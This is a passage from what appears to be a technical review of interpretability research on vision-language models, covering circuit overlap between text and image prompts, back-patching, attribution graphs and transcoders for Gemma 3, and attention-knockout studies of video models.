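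Suppose each circuit contains 10 of 100 parts and the two share four. $J$ is then 4/16, or 0.25. Two random circuits of this size would share about one part, giving a $J$ of 1/19, or about 0.05. The corrected score is 0.21, even though each circuit shares 40% of its parts with the other.

Overlap was close to zero at the data positions, 12% on average at the query positions and 38% at the generation position. The researchers say that 18% of components are shared overall, which appears to be roughly the average of the three scores.

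Differences in circuit size lower the score. Gemma's counting circuits contain 5% of the model's parts for text and 20% for pictures. Even if the text circuit lay entirely inside the picture circuit, the corrected score could not exceed 0.22. Some of the picture circuits are probably larger than necessary, because no published size lies between 10% and 20%, and two of the 20% circuits have a faithfulness above 92%. These sizes are for whole circuits, so it is unclear how much the size difference affects the query and generation positions.

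A score of 1 is also an unrealistic upper limit. Li and Subramani found that hardly any individual neurons recurred from one example of a task to another, so even two circuits derived from separate halves of the same text prompts might score well below 1 when compared. That score would be a better standard for judging the 12% and 38%.

### Swapping sections between circuits

Two circuits can have few parts in common and still do the same thing. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues exchanged one section at a time. For example, they ran the text prompts with the text circuit's parts at the data and generation positions but the picture circuit's parts at the query positions. They did the reverse for the picture prompts and averaged the two faithfulness scores $F$:

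$$\frac{1}{2}\left[F\left(c_T^D\cup c_P^Q\cup c_T^G,\ \text{text}\right)+F\left(c_P^D\cup c_T^Q\cup c_P^G,\ \text{pictures}\right)\right]$$

Here $c_T$ and $c_P$ are the text and picture circuits, and $D$, $Q$ and $G$ are the data, query and generation positions. The swap changes only which parts may run normally on a text prompt, while all others receive their values from the second prompt. It does not insert activations from a picture. The researchers then rescaled the result so that 1 is the original circuit's faithfulness and 0 is the faithfulness with random parts in the exchanged section.

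| Positions | Overlap between the circuits | Faithfulness after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Data | close to 0 | no better than with random parts |
| Query | 12% | high |
| Generation | 38% | high |

The parts that read the question and produce the answer for a picture can therefore do the same for a list, and vice versa. The researchers conclude that the two sets of parts, though different, implement similar functions. At the data positions, the swapped parts could not replace the originals. Mismatched positions do not explain this failure, because every swapped part ran at all data positions in this swap.

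The model reads practically the same question in both formats, which could explain the result at the query positions. Another possible explanation is that the shared 12% include the most important heads. The overlap score counts all parts equally, but a few of them may account for most of the effect. If those few are shared, the swap leaves them in place, and the circuit could stay faithful even if the other parts have nothing in common. Swapping only the parts that the two circuits do not share would show which explanation is right.

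### Back-patching

Because the formats seemed to differ mainly at the data positions, the researchers compared the vectors there. For each of the $n$ image tokens, they looked for the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer $\ell$, and averaged the similarities:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\,\cos\left(v_i^{\ell},t_j^{\ell}\right)$$

Here $v_i^{\ell}$ is the vector of an image token and $t_j^{\ell}$ is the vector of a text token. Similarity generally rose with depth, though in Gemma it was high through most of the model. The researchers suspected that image tokens come to resemble text only after later positions have read from them.

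*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for such a deadline in Qwen2.5-VL, a successor to one of the three models. The researchers made pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of black dots, and copied vectors from the model's run on one picture into its run on the other. Before about layer 15, copying the vectors at all the image tokens often changed the model's count. After that, the effect dropped sharply, and copying the vector at the last token of the prompt became more effective, with a peak at layer 23. Changes to the image tokens in the final layers therefore come too late to affect the count much.

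Back-patching makes the later vectors available earlier:

1. Run the model on a picture prompt and save the vectors of all image tokens at a later layer, or at three or five neighbouring layers.
2. Run the same prompt again, overwrite the image tokens at earlier layers with the saved vectors, and let the model continue.

The procedure does not change the model's weights. Averaged over all tasks and models, accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32% of the gap between pictures and text. Pixtral gained 17.8 points in sentiment analysis, about a quarter of the total gain across the fifteen combinations of task and model, while no model gained more than 2.4 points in factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard test with photographs, the three models gained between 3.2 and 4.6 points.

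Back-patching sends the image through some layers twice, so the extra computation alone might help. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied the same procedure to the text prompts. Accuracy improved less for text than for pictures in about 79% of cases. The main exception was factual recall in Qwen and Gemma, where text usually improved more. Repeating the procedure several times on the same picture nearly always lowered accuracy, apparently because the vectors became too different from those the earlier layers normally process.

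The text control is weaker than it seems because text had less room to improve. Gemma already got 98.7% of the sentiment descriptions right, so it could gain at most 1.3 points. A fairer control would use text tasks that the model gets wrong as often as the picture tasks. The reported gains are also the best from hundreds of layer combinations, and the researchers don't mention using separate prompts to choose the layers, so the gains are probably somewhat inflated.

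The experiment shows that early layers can make better use of the later vectors, but it doesn't show that similarity to text is the reason. For arithmetic and factual recall in Qwen, the best source was layer 11 of 28, which is before the middle of the network. The similarity measure also compares vectors only within the same layer, so it would not detect an early image token that resembles text from a later layer. Krojer and colleagues compared across layers and could match most image tokens with fitting words. A more direct test would be to remove whatever the saved vectors share with the matching text and check whether the gain disappears.

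### Length changes along with the format

The paired tasks use the same question, but the picture version has a longer input because Gemma turns every picture into 256 tokens. A banana in a picture also usually spans many of these tokens. The low overlap at the data positions could therefore result from the format, the number of positions, or how the relevant information is spread across them. Even at the last position, a head has to select from a few words in the text version and from hundreds of image tokens in the picture version.

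The prompts are also unusually uniform, with one-word answers and a fixed template instead of the schemas that Haklay and colleagues use. In factual recall, for instance, the researchers kept only names that made exactly five tokens when combined with the word "Consider". For numbers with several digits, the scores measure only the effect on the first digit. The results may not hold for open-ended questions about a photograph.

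Separating length from format would require several versions of the same counting question in one model:

- **Short list:** the seven words alone.
- **Padded list:** the same words with neutral filler between them, as long as the detailed picture.
- **Detailed picture:** the seven objects at, for example, 1,120 image tokens.
- **Coarse picture:** the same image at 70 tokens.

Gemma 4 would be suitable because it offers both of these image sizes. Length alone could explain the low overlap if the circuits for the short and padded lists shared as few parts as the circuits for the short list and the detailed picture. Format would be the more likely cause if the circuits for the two lists shared most of their parts but those for the padded list and the detailed picture shared few. Comparing the two pictures would show how much an image circuit depends on the number of tokens. The padded list would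 not match the detailed picture perfectly, since filler is irrelevant to the list while the background of a picture belongs to the scene.

### Counting with inputs of equal length

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, come closest to testing the same task in both formats. They trained a tiny model to count black stones on a Go board and the letter "c" in a string. The board has 361 points, each with its own image token, and the string has 361 characters, so the model has the same number of places to check in each. During training, the model saw up to 99 letters but at most 49 stones. It counted perfectly within these ranges, but its accuracy fell to zero on boards with 50 or more stones, even though it could write numbers up to 99.

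The image tokens still contained the number of stones. A linear classifier trained on boards with up to 49 stones recovered the correct count from these tokens on boards with as many as 120. For boards with 50 to 99 stones, the model could also judge whether a string had the same number of letters, with more than 70% accuracy (guessing would give 50%). But when it had to write the number, its errors clustered around a few answers, such as 49, 5 and 6. Length cannot explain this failure, because the model had no trouble with strings of the same length.

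Pang and colleagues locate the problem in the step that turns a quantity into a written number, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found that the parts producing the answer could be swapped between text and pictures. The two results are compatible, since the Go model failed on quantities it had never been shown in pictures, while the lists and pictures in the paired tasks contain only seven objects.

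Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of attention heads that the model needed for each format. In 73.58% of 6,400 examples, the two sets had no head in common. They take this as evidence of separate number systems for text and images. However, the language part of their model has only four heads, so two sets chosen at random would have no head in common 75% of the time if each contained one head, and about 17% of the time if each contained two. The figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the sizes of the sets.

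The researchers repeated some of their tests on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, using 36-point boards and 36-character strings. Accuracy on pictures dropped sharply above five stones, while accuracy on text remained much higher. A difference in length cannot easily explain this gap either, but they did not compare attention heads in the larger model. Classifiers again recovered the number of stones from most layers. Che and colleagues warn against relying on such results, because on very simple pictures a classifier can exceed 99% accuracy before the language model has processed anything.

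Che and colleagues also compared the 20 most important heads for counting in pictures with those for other visual tasks, which gives a rough yardstick for overlap between tasks. For tasks that require reasoning, more than a third of all heads in the two sets were shared, which means at least ten heads. The proportion of heads shared between different questions about pictures can therefore be about the same as the proportion of parts shared at the generation position when the same question is given in two formats. The comparison is loose because the measure for heads leaves out neurons, ignores positions and always uses sets of equal size.

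### When a picture contradicts what the model knows

Some experiments on conflicts between pictures and stored knowledge avoid large changes in input length. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, for example, uses the same picture for questions about the colour shown and an object's usual colour. Five models answered the question about the usual colour correctly only 18 to 56% of the time, because they tended to report the colour in the picture.

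The researchers then examined cases where a model answered both questions correctly. By patching at the last position, they identified 2.5 to 4.8% of the attention heads. Disabling the ones among them that promoted the switch between the two answers changed 68 to 96% of the answers based on knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those based on the picture. A model can therefore depend on particular heads for one source of information and not for another, even with the same number of image tokens.

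This makes it more plausible that the separate circuits in the paired tasks are not just an effect of length, but the evidence is indirect. Both runs include a picture, and the heads may respond partly to the wording of the question. When the researchers instead found heads by keeping the question and changing the picture, disabling those heads changed between 1.8% and 40.6% of the picture-based answers.

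The heads do not seem specific to colour. The researchers repeated the search with other odd pictures, such as a snowplough clearing sand, and again found 66 of the original 74 promoting heads across the five models. This second test was small, with only 17 to 33 usable examples per model.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* identifies 20 heads that favour the picture in each of LLaVA-NeXT and Gemma 3, and these heads seem to matter mainly in such conflicts. Suppressing their attention to the image did not change accuracy on ordinary yes-or-no questions about what a picture shows, whereas removing the picture reduced accuracy to chance. Heads that matter for one picture task may therefore be unnecessary for another, so separate circuits for a list and a picture of bananas do not imply that the model has one general system for text and another for images.

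## Attribution graphs for an image and a caption

The circuits that Nikankin and colleagues extracted show which heads and neurons a picture task depends on, but not what they represent. Attribution graphs can help with that because they consist of features. In February 2026, Yang and colleagues presented what they describe as the first such graphs for a vision-language model, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. A typical prompt is a photograph of Mars followed by the words "This is the planet".

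### What changes when the prompt contains a picture

Yang and colleagues freeze the attention patterns and compute edges as in the text method, but they train one ordinary transcoder per layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder has 163,840 features and, at every position, keeps the 48 most active and sets the rest to zero. The training data consist of 144,000 text passages of 2,048 tokens, 144,000 captioned photographs, and 72,000 pictures with questions and answers. Most of the examples contain a picture, but the pictures contribute only about 55 million tokens, compared with 295 million from the text passages.

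Paths in these graphs can start at text tokens, error terms, or image tokens, which are the 256 vectors that represent the picture in the language model's input. The graphs don't include the image encoder, so a researcher can trace an answer back to particular image tokens but can't see how the encoder produced them from the pixels.

Gemma 3's image tokens attend to each other in both directions, so an edge can run from the bottom right of a picture to the top left. Each head therefore has 65,536 possible links between image positions, compared with 32,896 for the same number of text tokens. The graph still has no loops, because every edge leads to a later layer or to the output.

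Labelling features is harder than for text, where a researcher can read the words on which a feature is most active. For image tokens, Yang and colleagues use a technique called attention rollout to estimate which parts of the picture the encoder drew on. In each of the encoder's last $K$ layers, they average the attention patterns of the most focused heads, add the identity matrix to account for what each position keeps of its own vector, and rescale the rows to sum to 1. They then multiply the resulting matrices:

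$$R=\tilde A^{(L-K+1)}\,\tilde A^{(L-K+2)}\cdots\tilde A^{(L)}$$

Here $L$ is the number of encoder layers. The researchers turn each row of $R$ into a heat map for one image token and lay it over the picture.

Each map belongs to a token rather than a feature, so a feature that responds to the token's colour has the same map as one that responds to its shape. Yang and colleagues also report that the maps sometimes miss the relevant region.

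Even an accurate map of the token may not show the object that a feature describes. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, using labelled features in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They checked whether the image token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay within a box around that object. It did 93% of the time with the DINOv2 encoder, but only 20% of the time with the widely used CLIP. Gemma 3's encoder, SigLIP, may have a similar problem because, like CLIP, it learned to match whole pictures with captions.

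### From Mars to Earth

In the circuit for the Mars photograph, features for planets in general lead to more specific ones. These converge on a feature that responds both to the word "Mars" and to pictures of the planet, and this feature contributes most to the answer. Yang and colleagues tested whether they could redirect such a circuit:

1. Compute one graph for a picture of Mars and another for a picture of Earth, both with the words "This is the planet".
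2. Identify the visual features for Mars in the middle layers of the first graph and those for Earth in the second.
3. Run the Mars picture again, suppress the Mars features and activate the Earth features.
4. Observe the features in later layers and the next word.

To change a feature, they adjust the residual stream at its layer $\ell$ and position $t$:

$$h_{\ell,t}\leftarrow h_{\ell,t}+(v-z)\,d$$

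Here $z$ is the feature's current activation, $v$ is the value the researchers choose, and $d$ is the direction in which the feature writes. To use invented numbers, lowering a Mars feature from 6 to 0 subtracts $6d$, and raising an Earth feature from 0 to 5 adds $5d$, where $d$ is different for each feature.

The later features and the answer both switched to Earth. The change in the later features supports the order of steps in the graph, because the researchers altered only features in the middle layers. But they took the Earth features from a run in which the model was about to answer "Earth", so activating them strongly enough might produce that word by some other route. Activating unrelated features equally strongly would have been a useful control.

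A similar test on text is easier to judge. Hanna and colleagues, who wrote the *circuit-tracer* library that Yang's team extended, used the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44.1% to 8.7%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30.3%. Yang and colleagues instead judge their interventions by inspecting how the predictions change. They also intervene only on the replacement model, and the same changes might have weaker effects in Gemma itself.

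### More than 400,000 active features

With 48 active features at each of 256 image positions in each of 34 layers, a single picture produces

$$256\times34\times48=417{,}792$$

active features before the model has read any text. A ten-token text prompt produces 16,320. A full table of connections between the picture's features would take about 349 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, the precision that Yang and colleagues use.

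They therefore trace only the most influential features, up to 7,500, which is also the default limit in Hanna and colleagues' library. This limit would keep 46% of the features for the ten-token prompt but keeps less than 2% for the picture. After further pruning, a graph usually contains fewer than 2,000 features.

Discarding so many features may do little harm. A patch of black sky next to Mars can also have 48 active features, most of them probably irrelevant to the answer. But Yang and colleagues do not report replacement or completeness scores like those for the text graphs, so it is unclear how much of the influence on the answer their graphs capture.

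They give these costs, measured on H100s, which are Nvidia processors for data centres:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training the transcoders | about 60 hours on 8 H100s |
| Computing one graph | 20 minutes on one H100 |
| Collecting examples to describe about 1,000 features | 20 H100-hours |
| Computing attention maps for 28,000 pictures | 2 hours on one H100, about 2 terabytes of storage |

Each graph explains only one output token. Yang and colleagues needed two steps for "sea otter" because it is two tokens. At 20 minutes per graph, a twenty-token caption would take almost seven hours, not including the time to label features.

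Finding good examples takes a lot of computation because image tokens are repetitive. A paragraph of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of useful examples of text features, whereas all 256 tokens of a simple picture may provide no more than a single text token does. To save computation, the researchers collect examples only for the features in a given graph. They also add 20 to 100 pictures related to the one in the graph. For instance, adding thirty pictures of sea otters made the features in the sea-otter graph easier to interpret. The added pictures could also mislead the researchers, because a feature for wet brown fur would then have many otters among its strongest examples.

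As with text, people still have to group the features by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method for text graphs that would reduce this work, but Yang and colleagues considered human annotation more accurate.

### Joint features, sums and six fingers

Yang and colleagues conclude that features combining visual and semantic information, such as the one for Mars, appear only from about layer 20 of 34. They argue that features in earlier layers mostly respond either to pictures or to text. *Line of Sight* (2025), which trained sparse autoencoders on a mixture of image and text tokens, also found that the two become more closely related in deeper layers.

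The exact layer is less certain. In their addition example, Yang and colleagues found that the picture activated features for numerals in lower layers, and they acknowledge that simple concepts may come together earlier. They also had trouble interpreting early features, which may represent colours and textures, and many features in the early transcoders were rarely active. They may therefore have missed joint features in these layers.

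Their evidence on arithmetic is mixed. For a picture of the sum 1 + 2, they found visual features for "3" in the intermediate layers and concluded that the model does part of the calculation visually. But they found features for mathematical operations in general in the middle and upper layers, and suggested that the addition happens there, in semantic rather than visual terms. They concede that they can't easily distinguish a feature that helps compute the answer from one that only represents it. One could investigate this by rendering all 100 sums of two single digits as pictures and recording which features respond to the operands and which to the result, much as Ameisen and colleagues did for text. Suppressing the visual "3" features would then show whether the answer depends on them.

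In another example, Gemma completes "The number of fingers in the image is" with "5" when the image shows a hand with six fingers. The graph contains a direct path from the image to this answer through features for a hand and the number five. The researchers found no feature for six, and the logit of "6" was no higher than that of unrelated digits such as 7. They suspect that the encoder does not represent the extra finger clearly enough, or that the language model does not use that information.

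The route to "5" is a plausible explanation of the wrong answer, but the missing "six" feature is weak evidence about what the encoder passed on. The graph keeps features according to their influence on the most likely outputs, so if the model represented six fingers but didn't use this information, the relevant features would probably be missing too. Pang and colleagues similarly found that a classifier could read the correct number of Go stones from the image tokens even though the model couldn't write it. Training such a classifier on hands with five and six fingers would help to show whether the encoder didn't pass on the number of fingers or the model didn't use it.

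The graphs also contain features for space shuttles when the picture shows only Mars. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a visual association between planets and spacecraft. The features could also be mislabelled, for instance if they respond to objects against a black sky and shuttles happen to be among the examples that activate them most strongly. Yang and colleagues studied only one model and drew every circuit by hand, so these findings are best treated as hypotheses about Gemma 3 rather than general facts about vision-language models.

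### Whether features learned from text fit pictures

Training transcoders on pictures would be unnecessary if those trained on text worked just as well. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, had already released text-trained transcoders for every layer of the same Gemma model. Yang and colleagues compared text-only training with training on text and images, using the fraction of variance unexplained:

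$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the MLP outputs}}$$

Transcoders trained on both text and images had a lower fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in every layer than those trained on text alone, especially in the middle of the model. But the researchers note that they tested each set on the kind of data it was trained on. The comparison therefore doesn't show how the text-trained transcoders perform on images.

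The two kinds of data may also have different variances. Suppose the mean squared error is 2 and the variance is 10 on text, while the error is 3 and the variance is 30 on the mixture. The FVU is then 0.20 for text and 0.10 for the mixture, even though the error is larger on the mixture. Adding images could easily raise the variance because image and text tokens have different vectors, and a transcoder might reproduce this difference without capturing much of what each image shows.

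Researchers have tested text-trained features directly on image tokens, but with sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) measured the reconstruction error at image tokens in each layer, and Kravets and colleagues later used the same measure on several models. In Gemma 2, text-trained features fitted image tokens poorly at first and better in later layers, but in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 they still fitted poorly in later layers.

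Kravets and colleagues then changed the vision-language model instead of the autoencoder. They trained the projection between the image encoder and the language model to produce vectors that the text features could reconstruct, using

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\lVert\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e^\ell)-e^\ell\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text, $e^\ell$ is an image token's vector at layer $\ell$, and $M$ is the set of layers to which the researchers apply the constraint. Afterwards, the labels of the most active features matched something in the picture more than three times as often. This avoids having to relabel the features, which the researchers estimate would take about half a million requests to a language model for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 alone. However, the result is a differently trained model, so the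 method can't explain the original one.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* adapted text-trained autoencoders to three vision-language models. Training the autoencoders on image tokens moved their features further from the original directions than training on text tokens did, which also suggests that text features fit images imperfectly. A fairly simple experiment is still missing for Gemma 3, which is to compare the errors of the *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders with those of a multimodal set of the same size on the same image tokens.

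### Grounding and hallucination

In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues published *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, a study of the same Gemma model with comparisons that Yang's team had not made. They trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders with 40,960 features per layer and kept the 64 most active features at each position. They used 200 million tokens of text, then 300 million from pictures with captions or questions. Training took about 7 hours per layer on an Nvidia A100, or roughly 238 GPU-hours for all 34 layers.

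The researchers wanted to know which image tokens contributed to a particular word in a caption. For each token, they added up the contributions of its features:

$$S=\sum_{\ell,i} f_i^\ell\left(d_i^\ell\cdot\nabla_{h^\ell}y\right)$$

Here $f_i^\ell$ is the activation of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, $d_i^\ell$ is the direction in which the feature writes, and the gradient measures how the word's logit $y$ changes with the MLP output $h^\ell$. They then removed the 1, 5 or 10 highest-scoring image tokens and measured the change in the word's probability.

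In the published examples, the tokens chosen with transcoders matched the word better than those chosen with autoencoders, and removing them usually lowered the word's probability more. Damianos and colleagues do not report averages over a larger set of pictures, and there is little reason to expect a difference from the formula. Summed over all features in a layer, the score is the reconstructed MLP output, minus a constant, multiplied by the gradient. Transcoders and autoencoders reconstruct the same output almost equally well, with 4.9% and 4.8% of the variance unexplained. If the researchers simply added the contributions, the differences probably came from reconstruction errors or the constants rather than from transcoders describing the model's computation better.

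A control experiment paired pictures with questions that can be answered without them, such as "What is the capital of France?". Removing the highest-scoring image tokens had almost no effect, but removing any others would probably have had little effect too. The more informative result is that the circuits contained hardly any connections from the picture to the answer, so the method does not find a visual explanation for every answer that follows a picture.

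Damianos and colleagues also tested whether the shape of a graph can reveal a hallucination, here an answer that is not true to the picture. They took 150 of Gemma's answers to questions from the HaloQuest benchmark, of which GPT-5 had labelled 50 correct and 100 hallucinated. These are the average properties of the graphs:

| Property | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes per path | 3.14 | 3.13 |
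| Layers spanned by a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Tokens between start and end of a path | 69.56 | 64.46 |
| Entropy of feature activations | 3.75 | 3.71 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 5.02% | 5.31% |

The last three differences are statistically significant but small. A simple classifier using all five properties reached an AUC of 0.68, meaning it would rank a random hallucinated answer above a random correct one 68% of the time. The random baseline scored 0.55 instead of the theoretical 0.50, which shows how small the sample is. The most influential property was the distance between tokens, which may partly reflect the length of the question or answer. A classifier given only these lengths would be a useful comparison.

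Damianos and colleagues also checked how specific their features were, using 10,000 pictures with captions. Only 4 of the 40,960 features in a layer were active on a single distinct token, while about half were active on between 21 and 100. Requiring a feature to be active on only one token is a strict test, because a useful feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "dogs" and "puppy". But 45 features were active on all 2,413 distinct tokens, so they can't represent any one concept.

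### Near-duplicate features and cross-layer transcoders

Yang and colleagues often found that many visual features in one graph seemed to represent nearly the same thing. Some of this repetition comes from training a separate transcoder for each layer, as with the "Copenhagen" features in Ameisen and colleagues' text graph. Yang and colleagues therefore propose cross-layer transcoders. They also suggest transcoders that adapt the number of active features, so that a patch of plain sky could have fewer than 48.

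Cross-layer transcoders would not remove all the repetition. Mars covers many image tokens, and the same feature can be active on each of them. Each activation is a separate node in the graph, so researchers would still have to merge nodes across positions.

Size is another obstacle. A feature in the first of 34 layers can write to all 34, one in the second layer to 33, and so on, so a cross-layer transcoder needs 595 decoder matrices instead of 34. With 163,840 features per layer, these matrices would contain about 250 billion weights, compared with 14 billion for ordinary transcoders and 4 billion in the model itself. McDougall and colleagues released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, neither of which accepts images.

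In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) describe an open-source library that makes the training easier. It divides the features among several processors, so that no single one has to hold the whole transcoder. It stores the model's activations in compressed form, which in their example reduced about 20 terabytes to about 4. Once few features are active, it reads only the decoder weights of those features. They used it to train a cross-layer transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s, using 300 million tokens of text. The transcoder had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and about 18 billion decoder weights, roughly a fourteenth of the number for Gemma above. The library can also collect examples and have a language model label the features. For researchers with fewer processors, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* points to another training library,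 from EleutherAI.

These savings apply to training and labelling, and Draye's team demonstrated them on text models. Gemma's activations would take about 2.7 times as much storage per token as Llama's, because Gemma has more layers and wider vectors. *CLT-Forge* still holds attention fixed when it computes a graph, and more efficient training would not remove that limitation.

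## Following information through a video

Attribution graphs are already unwieldy for a single image, and a video contains many images. Researchers who study video have mostly used a coarser method called attention knockout, which blocks attention between whole groups of tokens.

### From one picture to eight frames

Kim, Kim and Han (2025), in *Map the Flow*, trained a video version of LLaVA-NeXT, an open vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives eight frames, spaced evenly over the video. The image encoder divides each frame into a 24 by 24 grid, and averaging reduces this to 12 by 12, so the language model receives

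$$8\times12\times12=1{,}152$$

video tokens. For a one-minute clip, the frames are about seven seconds apart, so the model never sees most of what happens. One frame per second from an hour of video would come to 518,400 tokens at the same rate.

A clip of a man putting on a jacket can contain nearly the same frames as a clip of him taking it off, so the model has to use their order to tell the two apart. A single frame may not show which he is doing, and neighbouring frames mostly repeat the same man, room and jacket. In LLaVA-NeXT, tokens can attend only to earlier positions, so the model has to compare two frames at the later frame or in the text after the video.

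### The route through a single image

In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) had already used knockout to trace how information from a single image reaches the answer. They tested four LLaVA models on six types of question, with about 920 image-question pairs per type, and kept only pairs for which the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60, for example, is a change of −25%.

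In the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, which has 40 layers, blocking attention from the question to the image caused two drops. One occurred in roughly the first five layers and averaged about 60%. The other occurred around layer 10, averaging about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two. Information then moved from the question to the last position in the middle layers, and blocking this route caused a drop of up to 30%. Blocking direct attention from the last position to the image had little effect.

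Zhang and colleagues also blocked the image tokens showing objects named in the question separately from the other image tokens. The first drop came mostly from blocking the other tokens, and the second mostly from blocking the named objects. They concluded that the model first adds general information about the picture to the question tokens and later adds the relevant details. But the other tokens usually cover most of the picture, so blocking them also removes more attention, which could by itself make the first drop larger.

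### Blocking attention between frames

To test whether a video model compares frames, Kim and colleagues used knockout to stop each video token from attending to earlier frames, while still letting it attend to its own. The questions came from five tasks in TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed to exclude questions answerable from a static scene. As in the single-image study, they used only questions that the model got right.

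Blocking these links in the early to middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in all five tasks. The original LLaVA-NeXT, trained only on images, was mostly unaffected. The researchers conclude that training on video teaches the model to connect frames. This is plausible, but the image model may have guessed more of its correct answers, and blocking attention between frames wouldn't affect a guess.

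They then blocked attention between frames in half of the model's 32 layers at once. These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points, on questions that the model had answered correctly:

| Task | What the model has to tell | Layers 1–16 blocked | Layers 17–32 blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action antonym | whether someone puts on or takes off a jacket | 24.1 | 0.5 |
| Action sequence | which of two actions came first | 20.2 | 0.7 |
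| Scene transition | which of two scenes came first | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Moving direction | where an object moves | 44.8 | 1.7 |
| Object count | how many objects are moving at the start | 60.8 | 1.2 |

With the first half blocked, the model sometimes reversed events in its open-ended answers. It described a person standing up as sitting down, and a sphere moving right as moving left.

The contrast between the halves is strong evidence that the links matter early. But the first three tasks have two options each, so a model with no information about the order would lose about 50 points. The actual losses were less than half of that. The model may make part of the comparison at the question's tokens, which still have access to every frame.

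### From the video to the answer

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments on three more models and identified the layers where each route matters. They averaged the drops over blocks of five layers on the action-antonym task and kept the blocks where the drop exceeded 5%:

| Model | Layers in total | Between frames | Video to question | Question to last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 32 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–25 |
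| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion | 40 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–30 |
| Mini-InternVL, 4 billion | 32 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 11–30 |
| VideoLLaMA3, 7 billion | 28 | 1–15 | 6–20 | 21–28 |

The ranges are approximate because every knockout covered nine layers. Blocking only one layer hardly changed the answer, presumably because the same information could pass through the layers around it.

As in the single-image study, information passes from the question to the last position, and the answer's probability there rises once the question has taken in the visual information. The exchange between frames is new, and the early general impression is hard to find in the video models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, blocking the question's access to the video in the first five layers caused a drop of only 1.2%, compared with about 60% for a picture in the earlier model of the same size. The tasks and training also differ,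 so video itself may not be the cause.

Most of the information that the last position receives from the question comes from the correct option, such as "(A) Wear jacket". In three tasks, the option's tokens receive information mainly from the video. In the moving direction and object count tasks, information about the object goes first to the question's words about it and then to the option.

Without answer options, this route changes, and video and text meet mainly at the last position. As the model writes a longer answer, it relies increasingly on the verbs it has already written. A description of the route is therefore specific to a question format as well as a model.

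Information takes a similar route in an audio-visual model. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) reports that in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, blocking the question's access to sound and video caused large drops in the middle layers, while blocking the last position's direct access changed almost nothing. For recognising speech and identifying speakers, the flow from video tokens to audio tokens mattered more than the reverse. When sound and picture disagreed, the models in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) described the sound better if the generated text could not attend to the picture in deeper layers.

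### Removing more than half of the attention

If these routes are enough, the model should still work without the others. Kim and colleagues allowed each route only in its own layers. They blocked direct attention from the last position to the video everywhere, and stopped updating video and question tokens from other positions in late layers, where the answer should no longer need them. As a control, they removed the same number of links at random. A link here is a pair of positions in one layer, counted once for all heads. Each group of scores gives the accuracy in per cent with all links, the selected links and the random links:

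| Model | Links kept, in millions | TVBench | TOMATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7 billion | 10.8 of 25.7 (42%) | 51.5 / 51.2 / 40.1 | 30.2 / 29.2 / 23.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 13 billion | 14.3 of 32.2 (44%) | 55.1 / 54.6 / 41.5 | 27.2 / 27.4 / 23.8 |
| Mini-InternVL, 4 billion | 29.6 of 74.6 (40%) | 56.0 / 56.0 / 41.0 | 32.2 / 31.2 / 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3, 7 billion | 11.4 of 19.9 (57%) | 55.2 / 57.2 / 22.2 | 28.0 / 28.7 / 13.9 |

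(For the 13-billion-parameter model, the paper prints 37%, but its own counts give 44%.)

Keeping only the selected links lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The researchers had chosen the layers on a TVBench task, so the results on TOMATO, a separate benchmark of temporal reasoning, are the better test. On LongVideoBench, which uses longer videos, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT fell from 46.1% to 45.5%, though it still received just eight frames.

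The random control is weaker because random removal also cuts links between the words of the question, which can damage a model without depriving it of any particular visual information. VideoLLaMA3's 22.2% on TVBench is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model may no longer have been answering properly. Allowing the same routes in the wrong layers would be a fairer comparison.

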